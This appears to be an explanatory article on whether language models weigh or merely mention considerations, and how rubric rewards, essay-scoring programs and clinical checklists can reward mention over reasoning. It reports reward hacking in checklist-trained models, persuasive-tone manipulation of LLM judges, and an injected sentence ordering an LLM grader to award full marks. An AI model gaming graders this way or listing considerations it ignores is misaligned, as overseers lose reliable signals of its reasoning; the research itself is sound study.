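# Listing considerations without weighing them in AI model reasoning

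## What it means to weigh a consideration, and how a rubric becomes a reward

Language models often answer questions that call for judgment, such as which drug a hospital should stock or whether someone had good reason to break a promise. A typical answer lists several considerations (facts or values that bear on the decision) and then states a conclusion. The considerations may have shaped the conclusion, or the model may only have listed them. This difference now matters in practice because developers train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that are each worth points, and a model can meet many of those criteria just by mentioning a consideration.

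Suppose a hospital asks two models which of two drugs to stock. Drug A works somewhat better and drug B is somewhat safer. Both models note this and recommend A. New trial data then show that A is less safe than previously thought, and the hospital asks again. Model 1 now recommends B. Model 2 describes the new data accurately and calls them a serious concern, but still recommends A. A reader could not have predicted from the original answers which model would change its recommendation.

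### Mention and decision weight

All four of those answers mentioned safety. A mention is any appearance of a consideration in an answer, or in the reasoning trace that many models write before answering, whether or not it affects the conclusion. A consideration's decision weight is how strongly changing it changes the conclusion, across many cases. For Model 2, the decision weight of safety may well be zero.

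*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction formally. It defines two quantities for each concept in a question. The first is the probability that the model's explanation presents the concept as having influenced its answer. The second is the concept's causal effect, which is how much the model's distribution of answers changes, on average, when the concept takes a different value and everything else in the question stays the same. The paper calls explanations faithful to the extent that the two quantities rise and fall together across concepts. A sentence that mentions safety without giving it any role in the answer need not count as presenting safety as an influence.

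People distinguished listing reasons from weighing them long before there were language models. In a 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley, Benjamin Franklin described how he made hard decisions. He listed the reasons for and against, then compared their weights. Where he judged two reasons on one side equal to three on the other, he struck out all five, and he went on until he could see where the balance lay. He admitted that nobody can weigh reasons "with the Precision of Algebraic Quantities".

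For simple choices, a statistical model comes fairly close to that algebra. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, use one to describe how language models choose between two options that differ on a few graded attributes. Leaving out a constant that absorbs any general lean towards the option labelled A, it reads:

log-odds of choosing A over B = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + β₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

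Here a₁ and b₁ are the ratings of the two options on one consideration, and β₁ is that consideration's decision weight. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. At log-odds of 0 the model picks A half the time, at +1 about 73% of the time, and at −1 about 27%.

The hospital's question fits this form. Let low, medium and high ratings count as −1, 0 and 1, and let both models give efficacy a decision weight of 2. Model 1 gives safety a weight of 1.5 and Model 2 gives it zero. At first, A is high on efficacy and medium on safety, while B is medium on efficacy and high on safety. For Model 1, the log-odds are 2 × 1 + 1.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so it leans towards A. When A's safety drops to low, they become 2 × 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −1, so it leans towards B. The last two rows of the table repeat this with B low on efficacy.

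| Efficacy, A minus B | Safety, A minus B | Model 1 picks A | Model 2 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 62% | 88% |
| +1 | −2 | 27% | 88% |
| +2 | −1 | 92% | 98% |
| +2 | −2 | 73% | 98% |

When A is far more effective than B, both models still recommend A after the bad news about safety. In Model 1, the news lowered the probability of choosing A by 19 percentage points, but efficacy outweighed safety. In Model 2, safety had no effect. A tester who made only this change and looked only at the preferred drug would see the same result from both models and could not tell which had weighed safety.

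A changed conclusion in a single case is weak evidence too, because models answer with some randomness. Model 2 picks A 88% of the time, so if the hospital asks it the same question twice, the two answers will differ about 21% of the time. A tester who made A's safety data worse between the two questions might attribute a chance reversal to the new data. To avoid both errors, a tester can use the counterfactual test, changing a single consideration while holding the rest fixed, and repeat it across many cases with several samples of each.

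Psychologists studying human experts reached the same remedy. In policy capturing, a researcher shows someone many cases with varied facts and fits a regression to the person's judgments. According to *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*, the best index of a cue's importance is its raw regression weight, the expected change in the judgment for each unit of change in the cue. Decision weight is the same idea. In *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations in diagnostic decision making*, Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012) had eight doctors judge 45 patient scenarios each, and could identify which factors mattered to a diagnosis of suspected heart failure.

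Weights of this kind describe behaviour. The study protocol *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use of treatments?* notes that they predict a doctor's judgments and show which cues affected them, but do not necessarily reveal what the doctor was thinking. They also do not show what the weights should be. The colour of a drug's packaging should have a decision weight of zero, however often an answer mentions it. The additive form is also a simplification, since a sensible decision-maker might ignore small differences in safety and refuse any drug below some minimum.

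### How a rubric becomes a reward

Grading by rubric replaces the question "how good is this answer?" with a list of smaller questions. Each criterion on the list has a rubric weight, the number of points it carries. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The most direct way to turn these verdicts into one number is additive scoring:

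reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The w's are rubric weights, and each c is 1 if the judge's verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. Dividing by the total makes scores comparable between questions whose rubrics differ in length. Rubric weights are easy to confuse with decision weights. The rubric's writer chooses the rubric weights, which determine how answers are scored. A decision weight is a property of the model's behaviour and can be measured only by experiment.

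A training question from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) shows how the sum works. A man of 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones, worth 1.0 each, are applying the formula and recommending about 150. The three important ones, worth 0.7 each, are explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, showing the calculation along with the reduced dose, and using the patient's data. An optional remark on the severity of the acidosis is worth 0.3. Avoiding the listed pitfall of omitting the danger of overcorrection is worth 0.9. The weights total 5.3.

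Because the score is a sum, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, as two invented answers show. The first works through the formula, cites the patient's data, remarks on how severe the acidosis is, explains why doctors start with a partial correction, warns against overcorrection, and then recommends the full 780. It misses the criterion for the dose and, on a strict reading, the one for the calculation, so it scores 3.6 ÷ 5.3, or 0.68. The second says only that the man should get about 150, because correcting the whole deficit at once is dangerous. It scores 2.6 ÷ 5.3, or 0.49, so the answer that could hurt the patient scores higher. The scoring formula doesn't rule out such answers, but whether models in training produce them is an empirical question.

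Reinforcement learning then makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Gunjal and colleagues start with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and have it write 16 answers to each question. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores them, and a training algorithm called GRPO adjusts the model to make answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Because GRPO compares answers within the group, the model learns only from differences between them. If all 16 recommend the same dose, the criterion for the dose cannot distinguish them, so the model learns only from differences in the rest of their content.

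The judge can also read the question, the answer and the entire list, and give a single rating from 1 to 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes this version too. A judge that reads everything at once might notice when an answer recommends something it also warns against. According to the survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026), this method is less transparent because nobody can see how much each criterion contributed to the rating.

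Either kind of score risks reward hacking, in which training raises the score while the answers move away from what its designers meant it to measure. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an early and fairly mild case. In initial experiments, models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. An overview can mention every item on a checklist without satisfying any of them. To address this, the team added one requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight: the answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and suit its context.

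### Where rubric rewards came from

Rubrics come from education. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no statements. Much of the recent work on training uses atomic rubrics.

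The method spread because the alternatives had limits. In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests, and reinforcement learning on such checks works well. Medical advice and research reports can rarely be checked this way, so developers had relied on reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to give each answer a single score. *The Rules of the Game* lists three problems with these models: the score gives little indication of why one answer beat another, training takes large amounts of preference data, and the models are prone to reward hacking. A judge with no rubric doesn't need that data, but its standards are implicit and its verdicts are often inconsistent. A rubric puts the standards in writing, so people can read, debate and correct them.

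HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 as a test of medical answers rather than a training method, became the model of a rubric written by experts. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 unique criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A conversation's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria that apply, including penalties, divided by the largest positive total available. Every conversation then counts equally in the average, however long its rubric, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the same protocol.

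*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers testing their own company's medical assistant, reproduces the criteria for one emergency. A doctor writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and that their blood pressure is falling. A response earns 10 points for telling the doctor to call for help within the first sentence or two, and loses 10 for failing to direct the doctor to emergency help. It earns 8 for recommending factor replacement with a specific dose and 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation. The assistant mentioned fluids but neither told the doctor to call for help nor gave a dose, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25. The penalty worked in this case, because the credit for mentioning fluids could not make up for missing the most important step. The format has still needed some repair. Longer answers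 have more room to meet criteria, and a later version, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its scores for response length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

Two papers from July 2025 moved checklists from testing into training. Viswanathan and colleagues had a large model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. A judge scored pairs of answers from 0 to 100 on every item, with help from small programs where code could check the item exactly. A weighted average of the scores determined which answer was better. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the better answers, using direct preference optimization. Of the training signals they compared, only checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. The share of FollowBench tasks on which it satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, and its score on InFoBench, another test of following instructions, rose from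 78.1 to 84.1. Training with one conventional reward model gave much better results on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, but made the model worse at following detailed constraints.

On FollowBench, the largest gain, from 60.0% to 66.4%, came on "content" constraints, which narrow down what an open-ended answer should cover. The paper's example is a question about how strong economic data might affect the US Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates, with a request to consider inflation. Viswanathan and colleagues take the gain as a sign that checklists lead models to attend to the whole instruction. It is good that the answer now discusses inflation, as the user asked, but it can satisfy the constraint by saying something sensible about inflation without changing its forecast for interest rates.

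Gunjal and colleagues applied rubrics to reinforcement learning in medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each field. In their best version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating. This raised the HealthBench score by up to 31%, in relative terms, over training with a judge that had no rubric, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. The weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call potentially brittle, did somewhat worse.

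The comparison behind the 31% slightly favors rubrics, because the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and the judge without a rubric had not. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench questions, training with a plain judge led to a score of 23.9%, and training with a judge that could compare each answer with a reference led to 31.7%. Rubrics written with the reference in view reached 35.9%, but rubrics written without it reached only 32.0%, so much of the benefit seems to have come from the reference. In another of the paper's experiments on this benchmark, removing the labels for how important each criterion was did not lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

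The GPQA result deserves more attention than its size suggests, because GPQA is multiple-choice and gives no credit for merely mentioning a consideration. If training on rubrics had only taught the model to add superficial details to its answers, its accuracy on GPQA should not have risen. HealthBench grades by rubric, so a model that has learned to satisfy rubrics has an advantage on it whether or not its medical judgment has improved. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also judged both the training and the test. However, a GPQA question has one right option, so answering it requires very little weighing of one consideration against another.

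Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics also helped judges of every size tell a physician-approved answer from a deliberately worsened copy, and that the smallest judges improved most. Mentioning a consideration can be useful even if it had no effect on the model's conclusion. For example, a doctor who reads that a drug interacts badly with something the patient already takes can act on the warning, whatever the model recommends.

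### The two claims

Some claim that the rubrics used in this kind of training award points for mention, and the wording of many criteria supports this. One rubric gives 7 points for "Mentions fluid resuscitation", and the instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric writer include the sample criterion "Mentions that CT does not require contrast". The same instructions require every pitfall to begin with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A presence criterion is one that an answer meets by including something, rather than by being correct or leaving something out. The criterion for the bicarbonate dose is different because it tests the recommendation itself. One can count how much of a typical rubric consists of presence criteria and how readily judges accept a mention that doesn't affect the answer's conclusion.

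The claim about points does not establish the stronger claim that training on such rubrics weakens the link between considerations and conclusions, so that a model goes on naming safety while safety's decision weight falls. Mentioning a consideration is easier than changing a conclusion, so a model under pressure to raise its score may learn only to mention more. But rubrics usually reward the right conclusion as well, and a model that writes out a consideration before it answers can use that text in reaching the answer, which could make the consideration count for more. A third possibility is that the decision weight was near zero all along and training added only the words. A rubric score can rise in all three cases, so telling them apart takes counterfactual tests on the same model before and after training.

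## Automated essay scoring and the essays written to fool it

Testing companies were scoring essays by formula long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric, and critics have spent years trying to get undeserved scores from those formulas. Their attempts are relevant to the claim about points because they show how much credit a text can earn for containing the right things even when it argues badly or says nothing.

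Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s, coined the terms "trin" and "prox" in 1966. A trin is an intrinsic quality that an examiner cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox is something countable that tends to accompany a trin, such as the proportion of the essay's words that are not on a list of common words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, uses a home library to show that a prox can occur without its trin. Someone whose walls are lined with books is probably well read, but an interior decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

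### How e-rater reaches a score

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate school admission, has used a scoring program called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are based on error rates in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two measure vocabulary by the rarity of the words and their average length in letters. Another two compare the essay's words with those of earlier essays on the same question that received high or low marks.

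The last two features, organisation and development, generally carry the most weight. A program that learned from hand-annotated essays labels each passage as, for example, a thesis, a main idea, a supporting idea or a conclusion. The organisation feature measures how far the essay falls short of a standard five-paragraph plan, with an introduction, three main ideas that each have support, and a conclusion. Development is based on the average length of the labelled passages. The score is then a weighted sum:

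score = a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Each z is the essay's value on one feature, in standard deviations from the average essay, and each w is that feature's weight. The constants a and b give the machine's scores the same average and spread as a human rater's. This is close to additive scoring, but with measurements instead of a judge's yes-or-no verdicts. Strength on one feature can make up for weakness on another. The organisation feature resembles a set of presence criteria, because an essay gets credit for having a supporting idea after each main idea, whether or not that idea actually supports the main one.

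Organisation and development together favour long essays, because an essay's length is roughly the number of its passages times their average length, though none of the ten features is itself a word count. Perelman reports that several early scoring programs gave the Gettysburg Address, at 271 words, only 2s and 3s. Attali and Burstein themselves point out that a scorer based only on length would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another, but would clearly not be valid.

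Agreement with human marks is therefore weak evidence about what a scorer responds to, and it can mislead people about the human raters too. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014), a collection of research summaries from ETS, describes a study of essays on 113 GRE topics. E-rater's scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.80 with its two features for topic vocabulary and at 0.79 without them. The researchers concluded that human raters had not given much importance to content. But among people who are trying to write well, those with better arguments may also write longer and cleaner essays, so form would predict the marks even if the raters were judging the argument. Telling the two explanations apart requires essays that have good form and weak arguments, or the reverse.

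### Stumping e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues collected essays of this kind for ETS. They invited writing experts to trick an early version of the program, and 27 people took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. The writers received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, the researchers asked them to write one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower, and to explain their reasons. Two trained readers then marked every essay on the usual 1-to-6 scale. They knew the study's general aim but not what each writer intended.

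Raising the score was much easier than lowering it. Of the 30 essays that their writers expected to score too high, 26 did. Twenty of these scored at least one point above the readers' average mark, eight of them at least two points above it, and three at least three points above it. Of the 24 essays meant to score too low, only ten did.

The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with the first sentence reworded, a few key words replaced and the other sentences reordered. Writers also succeeded with faulty logic, rambling and missing the point, so long as they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. According to the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2013), some essays that earned a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from readers used key phrases from the question but simply agreed with it instead of analysing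 it, as the task required.

In a companion study of ordinary essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students, e-rater came within a point of human raters 93% of the time. On the essays written to fool it, the figure was about 65%, while the human readers still came within a point of each other 92% of the time. The readers evidently did respond to argument when form no longer predicted it. The sample of trick essays was small, and its writers had unusual expertise and a guide to the scorer. ETS responded by having e-rater flag such repetition and send those essays straight to human raters, according to a later summary by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014).

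ETS was also cautious about how much e-rater should count. When the GRE adopted it in 2008, ETS planned to use it as a check on the human rater. If the two scores were within half a point of each other, the human score would stand, and otherwise a second person would read the essay. By 2020, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the human and machine scores when the two closely agreed.

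### The BABEL generator and ETS's reply

Defenders of machine scoring argued that experts might fool these programs but students could not. In 2014 Perelman, a retired director of writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out to test this with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman. They met once a week for four weeks and built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, which turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. One essay that earned a 6 includes the sentence "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic."

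Perelman submitted 19 pairs of these essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, which used e-rater. None of the 38 scored below 4, and 16 received the top score of 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. The site's comments on the top-scoring nonsense included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue". The scores and word counts that Perelman lists in *BABEL Generator*, the project's web page, show how steadily the score rose with length:

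| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–949 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950–999 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

This is close to a counterfactual test of the scorer, because all 38 essays were equally meaningless, so quality of argument cannot explain why some scored higher. However, Perelman made the longer essays by interleaving paragraphs from two shorter ones, so they had more paragraphs as well as more words. Another essay, at 1,071 words, got no score because it exceeded the length limit.

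ETS responded by developing a detector. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays for five exam tasks and confirmed that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. They attribute these scores to e-rater's formula, which adds up feature values without checking whether the combination is normal. BABEL essays have almost no spelling errors, plenty of transitions and extremely rare words, each of which raises the sum. The researchers trained a classifier on e-rater's features to recognise the abnormal combination, and it correctly classified all 41,260 test essays as nonsense or honest attempts. Among 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than a hundred (76 according to the abstract, though the counts in the paper's table add up to 90), and human raters had given all but one of these a 1 or less.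 Cahill, Chodorow and Flor received a patent on the method in 2023.

Perelman replied that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam hall. But students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and he thinks the detector would almost certainly miss that. He also points out that e-rater's underlying scores had changed little for some tasks. A newer version still gave almost all the nonsense essays a 5 on a task that asks people to compare two sources.

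Cahill and colleagues concede that BABEL is an extreme case and that an essay with a little nonsense mixed into reasonable text may be harder to catch. They also cite an earlier ETS experiment in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left the score unchanged for 80 to 90% of essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

On one type of GRE essay, e-rater scored real test takers from China about 0.6 standard deviations higher than human raters did. ETS researchers, whom Perelman quotes, conjectured that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which a human would recognise as slightly off topic but e-rater would reward. In a separate ETS survey of 199 GRE candidates, only 4% said they had memorised essays, though these were volunteers who did slightly better than average on the exam. Perelman also gives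 an example that predates e-rater. In 1983 Kenneth Bruffee described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which human readers immediately noticed that paragraph after paragraph used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order.

### Graders built on language models

Neural networks replaced hand-chosen features with patterns learned from marked essays, but this alone did not solve the problem. In *Calling Out Bluff*, Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) damaged school essays in ways any reader would notice, such as by shuffling the sentences or inserting song lyrics, false statements or unrelated lines from Wikipedia. They gave the essays to five automated scorers, four of them neural. People took off about 3 to 4 points on a ten-point scale. Depending on the type of damage, the automated scorers took off at most 2 points or added up to 1, and unrelated material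 raised scores on average. One scorer used BERT, an early language model, and had been trained partly on essays with shuffled paragraphs.

Today's language-model judges follow written instructions and can explain what an essay argues, so gibberish is a poor test of them. A more relevant test is whether text that adds nothing to the argument can still change the score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions of mathematics problems. The judges scored these solutions up to 8% higher on average, even though tone has no bearing on whether a solution is correct. Larger models were not much more resistant, and instructions meant to counter the persuasion did not remove the effect.

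A cruder attack had a larger effect. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers took 100 ninth-grade essays and added a sentence to each ordering the grader to give full marks. GPT-4.1 raised its scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and by at least 2 points for every essay. Newer models may resist the command, and a human checking the essays would probably catch it. The attack also exploits the grader's tendency to follow instructions, which is a different weakness from giving credit for points an essay only mentions.

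To test directly whether a scorer gives credit for merely mentioning points, researchers could keep every point and connective in an essay, break or reverse the reasoning that joins them, and see whether the mark falls. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) describes a similar experiment on scientific peer review. Researchers deliberately damaged papers, or the authors' replies to reviewers, and asked language models for an overall verdict. Damaged papers often had a better chance of acceptance, and incomplete, hostile or unclear replies raised the score in most cases. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that the models give credit for mentioning points, because an incomplete reply presumably mentions fewer of them.

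Some current scorers still reward form by design. *ArguLens* (2026), an open-source system that uses fine-tuned language models, bases its score on 31 features, including the word count and whether the essay contains both a counterclaim and a rebuttal. The second of these has the same value whether the rebuttal is strong or weak, although the list of features does not show how much it contributes to the score. Language models can now produce essays with any amount of length, transitions and varied vocabulary, and unlike BABEL's essays, these make sense. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), Zhong, Hao and colleagues, most of them at ETS, examined essays written by language models and concluded that e-rater needs new features to capture deeper thinking.

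### From essay scores to rubric rewards

A rubric reward that adds up points has the same arithmetic weakness as e-rater, and training tests it many more times. The writers in *Stumping E-Rater* worked from a description of the scorer and produced 63 essays. A single pass through the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used for training would produce about 320,000 scored answers. The model can learn to exploit the weakness without a description of the judge or any intention to deceive it, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

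ETS's remedy would be hard to apply to AI model reasoning. The detector worked because BABEL essays look very different from honest ones, and ETS could send the few it flagged to a human reader. A model's answer that names every relevant factor and then ignores half of them is fluent and on topic, so its vocabulary and grammar would not reveal the problem. People also could not reread hundreds of thousands of answers.

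But the easiest tricks fail when a judge grades an answer on its meaning. A BABEL essay could not meet the criterion requiring about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, because it would not contain the dose. Repeating a paragraph should earn nothing when each criterion counts only once. Judges do sometimes credit criteria that an answer fails to meet. A more basic problem is that an answer can meet a presence criterion with an accurate sentence that plays no part in the recommendation. Awarding those points is correct, so a better judge would award them too.

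None of these studies measured how automated scoring affects the writer. The linguistics professors who tricked e-rater could presumably still write a sound essay afterward, and BABEL couldn't argue in the first place. Perelman predicts that machine scoring would force teachers to drill word lists and padding. The Brooklyn essays suggest that students do pick up such habits, but not whether those students also reasoned worse. An experiment could test this by coaching some students for the machine and others for a human reader, then having people mark how well each group argues. The result might not apply to language models, because a student can use exam tricks only in exams, whereas training a model on a reward changes the same parameters it uses for all its other answers.

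## Checklists in clinical examinations and operating rooms

Medical schools also grade by checklist, but the examiner is usually a doctor who watches the student at work and can tell whether the student is following what the patient says. If a student still earns marks for mechanically completing the steps, the fault is in the checklist, not in the examiner's ability to understand.

### How an OSCE is scored

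Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) in the early 1970s to make clinical exams fairer and more uniform. Students rotate through timed stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) describes a final exam in Rwanda with 36 students and 15 stations of 12 minutes each. At every station, an examiner filled in a checklist worth 20 marks and then gave an overall rating of fail, borderline or pass.

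A traditional checklist item is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the student asked when the symptoms started. Most such items are presence criteria, and adding up the answers is additive scoring. An overall rating lets the examiner consider the whole performance, but it depends more on the examiner's experience, and one good impression can influence how the examiner judges the rest.

In Rwanda, students' total scores on the checklist and on the examiners' overall ratings correlated at 0.92. But no student failed any station on the checklist, while the overall ratings included six fails. So two measures can rank students almost identically and still disagree about particular performances. However, the same examiner gave both scores, and nobody checked independently whether those six performances deserved to fail.

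### Why experienced doctors scored lower

The best-known evidence against checklists comes from Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. The study compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute interviews with actors playing psychiatric patients, and an examiner scored the interviews using a yes-or-no checklist and an overall rating. The practising physicians received significantly higher overall ratings than the other two groups, but significantly lower checklist scores.

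The usual explanation is that experienced doctors recognise a pattern early and skip questions when no possible answer would change their diagnosis. Clinical clerks can't yet tell which questions to skip, so they ask more and earn more marks.

The diagnoses only partly fit this explanation. Participants gave one diagnosis after two minutes and another at the end. All three groups became more accurate in between, with no significant difference between the groups. So asking fewer of the listed questions apparently did not make the physicians less accurate. But if they had recognised the pattern much sooner, they would probably have been more accurate than the other groups at two minutes. With 14 people in each group and only two cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

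*The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), a follow-up with the same design, classified every utterance in the videotaped interviews. Questions made up 76% of what clerks said and 67% of what experienced physicians said. The rest included summaries, empathic remarks and information for the patient, which earn no credit on a checklist that only counts questions. However, the groups differed significantly only in their use of summaries, and the researchers described the patterns as subtle. A more direct test of the explanation would be to give the physicians the answers to the questions they skipped and see whether any changed their diagnosis.

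If the explanation is right, presence criteria can penalise selective answers as well as reward empty mentions. An answer that discusses only the three considerations that decide a case can score lower than one that lists ten, even if both reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. Training would then favour the longer list, without necessarily changing how much any consideration affects the decision.

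### Evidence in favour of checklists

Later research is more favourable to checklists. Wood and Pugh, in *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?* (2019), point out that the case against them rests mainly on those two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three exams taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. At 13 stations, checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with training. At one station, only the overall ratings rose. The other 13 fitted neither pattern. This is good evidence that the 1999 result does not hold for OSCEs in general, but it is weaker evidence about experts, because a fourth-year resident may still work through questions that a family physician with many years of practice would skip.

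Ilgen and colleagues (2015) reviewed 45 studies that used both checklists and overall rating scales to assess health professionals in simulations. The two scores correlated at 0.76 on average, and examiners agreed with one another about equally well with either method. Overall ratings were more consistent from station to station, and the reviewers thought they might better capture finer aspects of expertise. They also noted that every task needs its own checklist, but one rating scale can serve many tasks.

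As with the essay scorers, a high correlation between checklist scores and overall ratings doesn't show what either one measures. One way to find out is to compare both with a third measure. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, overall ratings of 144 residents had a correlation of 0.27 with their knowledge test results. The correlation for checklist scores was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Both correlations are low and close together, so they are only slight evidence against checklists.

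Newer checklists are designed to give more marks for more important actions. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes a final-year exam with a median of 13 checklist items per station. Some items are "key features" that carry extra marks. Others group related actions. For example, asking about a patient's history of falls and risk of pressure ulcers is a single item worth 0, 1 or 4 marks, depending on how well the student does it. According to *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, many schools also require students to pass a minimum number of stations, so that high marks in some stations cannot make up for failing too many others.

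To see whether the weights mattered, Homer and colleagues rescored the same performances with one mark per item and no partial credit. The pass rate rose only from 88.9% with the original weights to 89.7%, but eight students (3%) got a different result. Assuming that about a tenth of the students were near the pass mark, the researchers estimate that the scoring method decided the outcome for roughly 30% of that group. Scores with the original weights matched the examiners' overall grades slightly better, sharing 53% of the variation instead of 51%.

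The simple version dropped partial credit as well as the weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The rescoring also took place after the exam, so it could not change how the students behaved. A model adapts to its scoring rule during training, so a change that barely affects the scores of finished answers could have a larger effect on the answers the model learns to write.

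### Students who prepare for the form

Examiners think students adapt too. Hyde, Fessey and colleagues (2022), in *OSCE rater cognition*, interviewed 31 senior doctors in England, Scotland and Ireland while they watched videos of competent students taking OSCE stations. Many complained that students could pass by rote. One said a student in a video was "just ticking all the boxes" and thinking about which points to cover instead of about the patient. Another had tried to teach first-year students how to put an examination together and found they only wanted to know how to get marks.

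One examiner commented on a student who had placed his hand on a patient's chest to feel for a heave or a thrill, which are movements and vibrations that can indicate heart disease. The examiner thought the student had moved on too quickly to feel a subtle one. A yes-or-no item would give the student the mark because he had performed the step, though he could have learned little from it.

Such interviews can't show that the checklist caused the behaviour, because an anxious or inexperienced student might rush through an examination however the school scored it. A stronger study would lead some students to expect a checklist and others an overall rating, then score them all the same way. This would be the closest human parallel to training a model against a rubric. McIlroy, Hodges and colleagues addressed this question in *The effect of candidates' perceptions of the evaluation method on reliability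 of checklist scores in an objective structured clinical examination* (2002). Reliability, the outcome in their title, is how consistently the scores distinguish one student from another. A change in reliability could suggest that students respond to the scoring they expect, but it would not show whether they had stopped using the patient's answers to reach a diagnosis. Measuring that would require a counterfactual test in which the actors varied their answers.

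### Boxes ticked for steps that nobody performed

In operating rooms, qualified professionals use checklists to prevent harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The team stops at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision (the "time-out") and before the patient leaves the room. At each stop they confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies.

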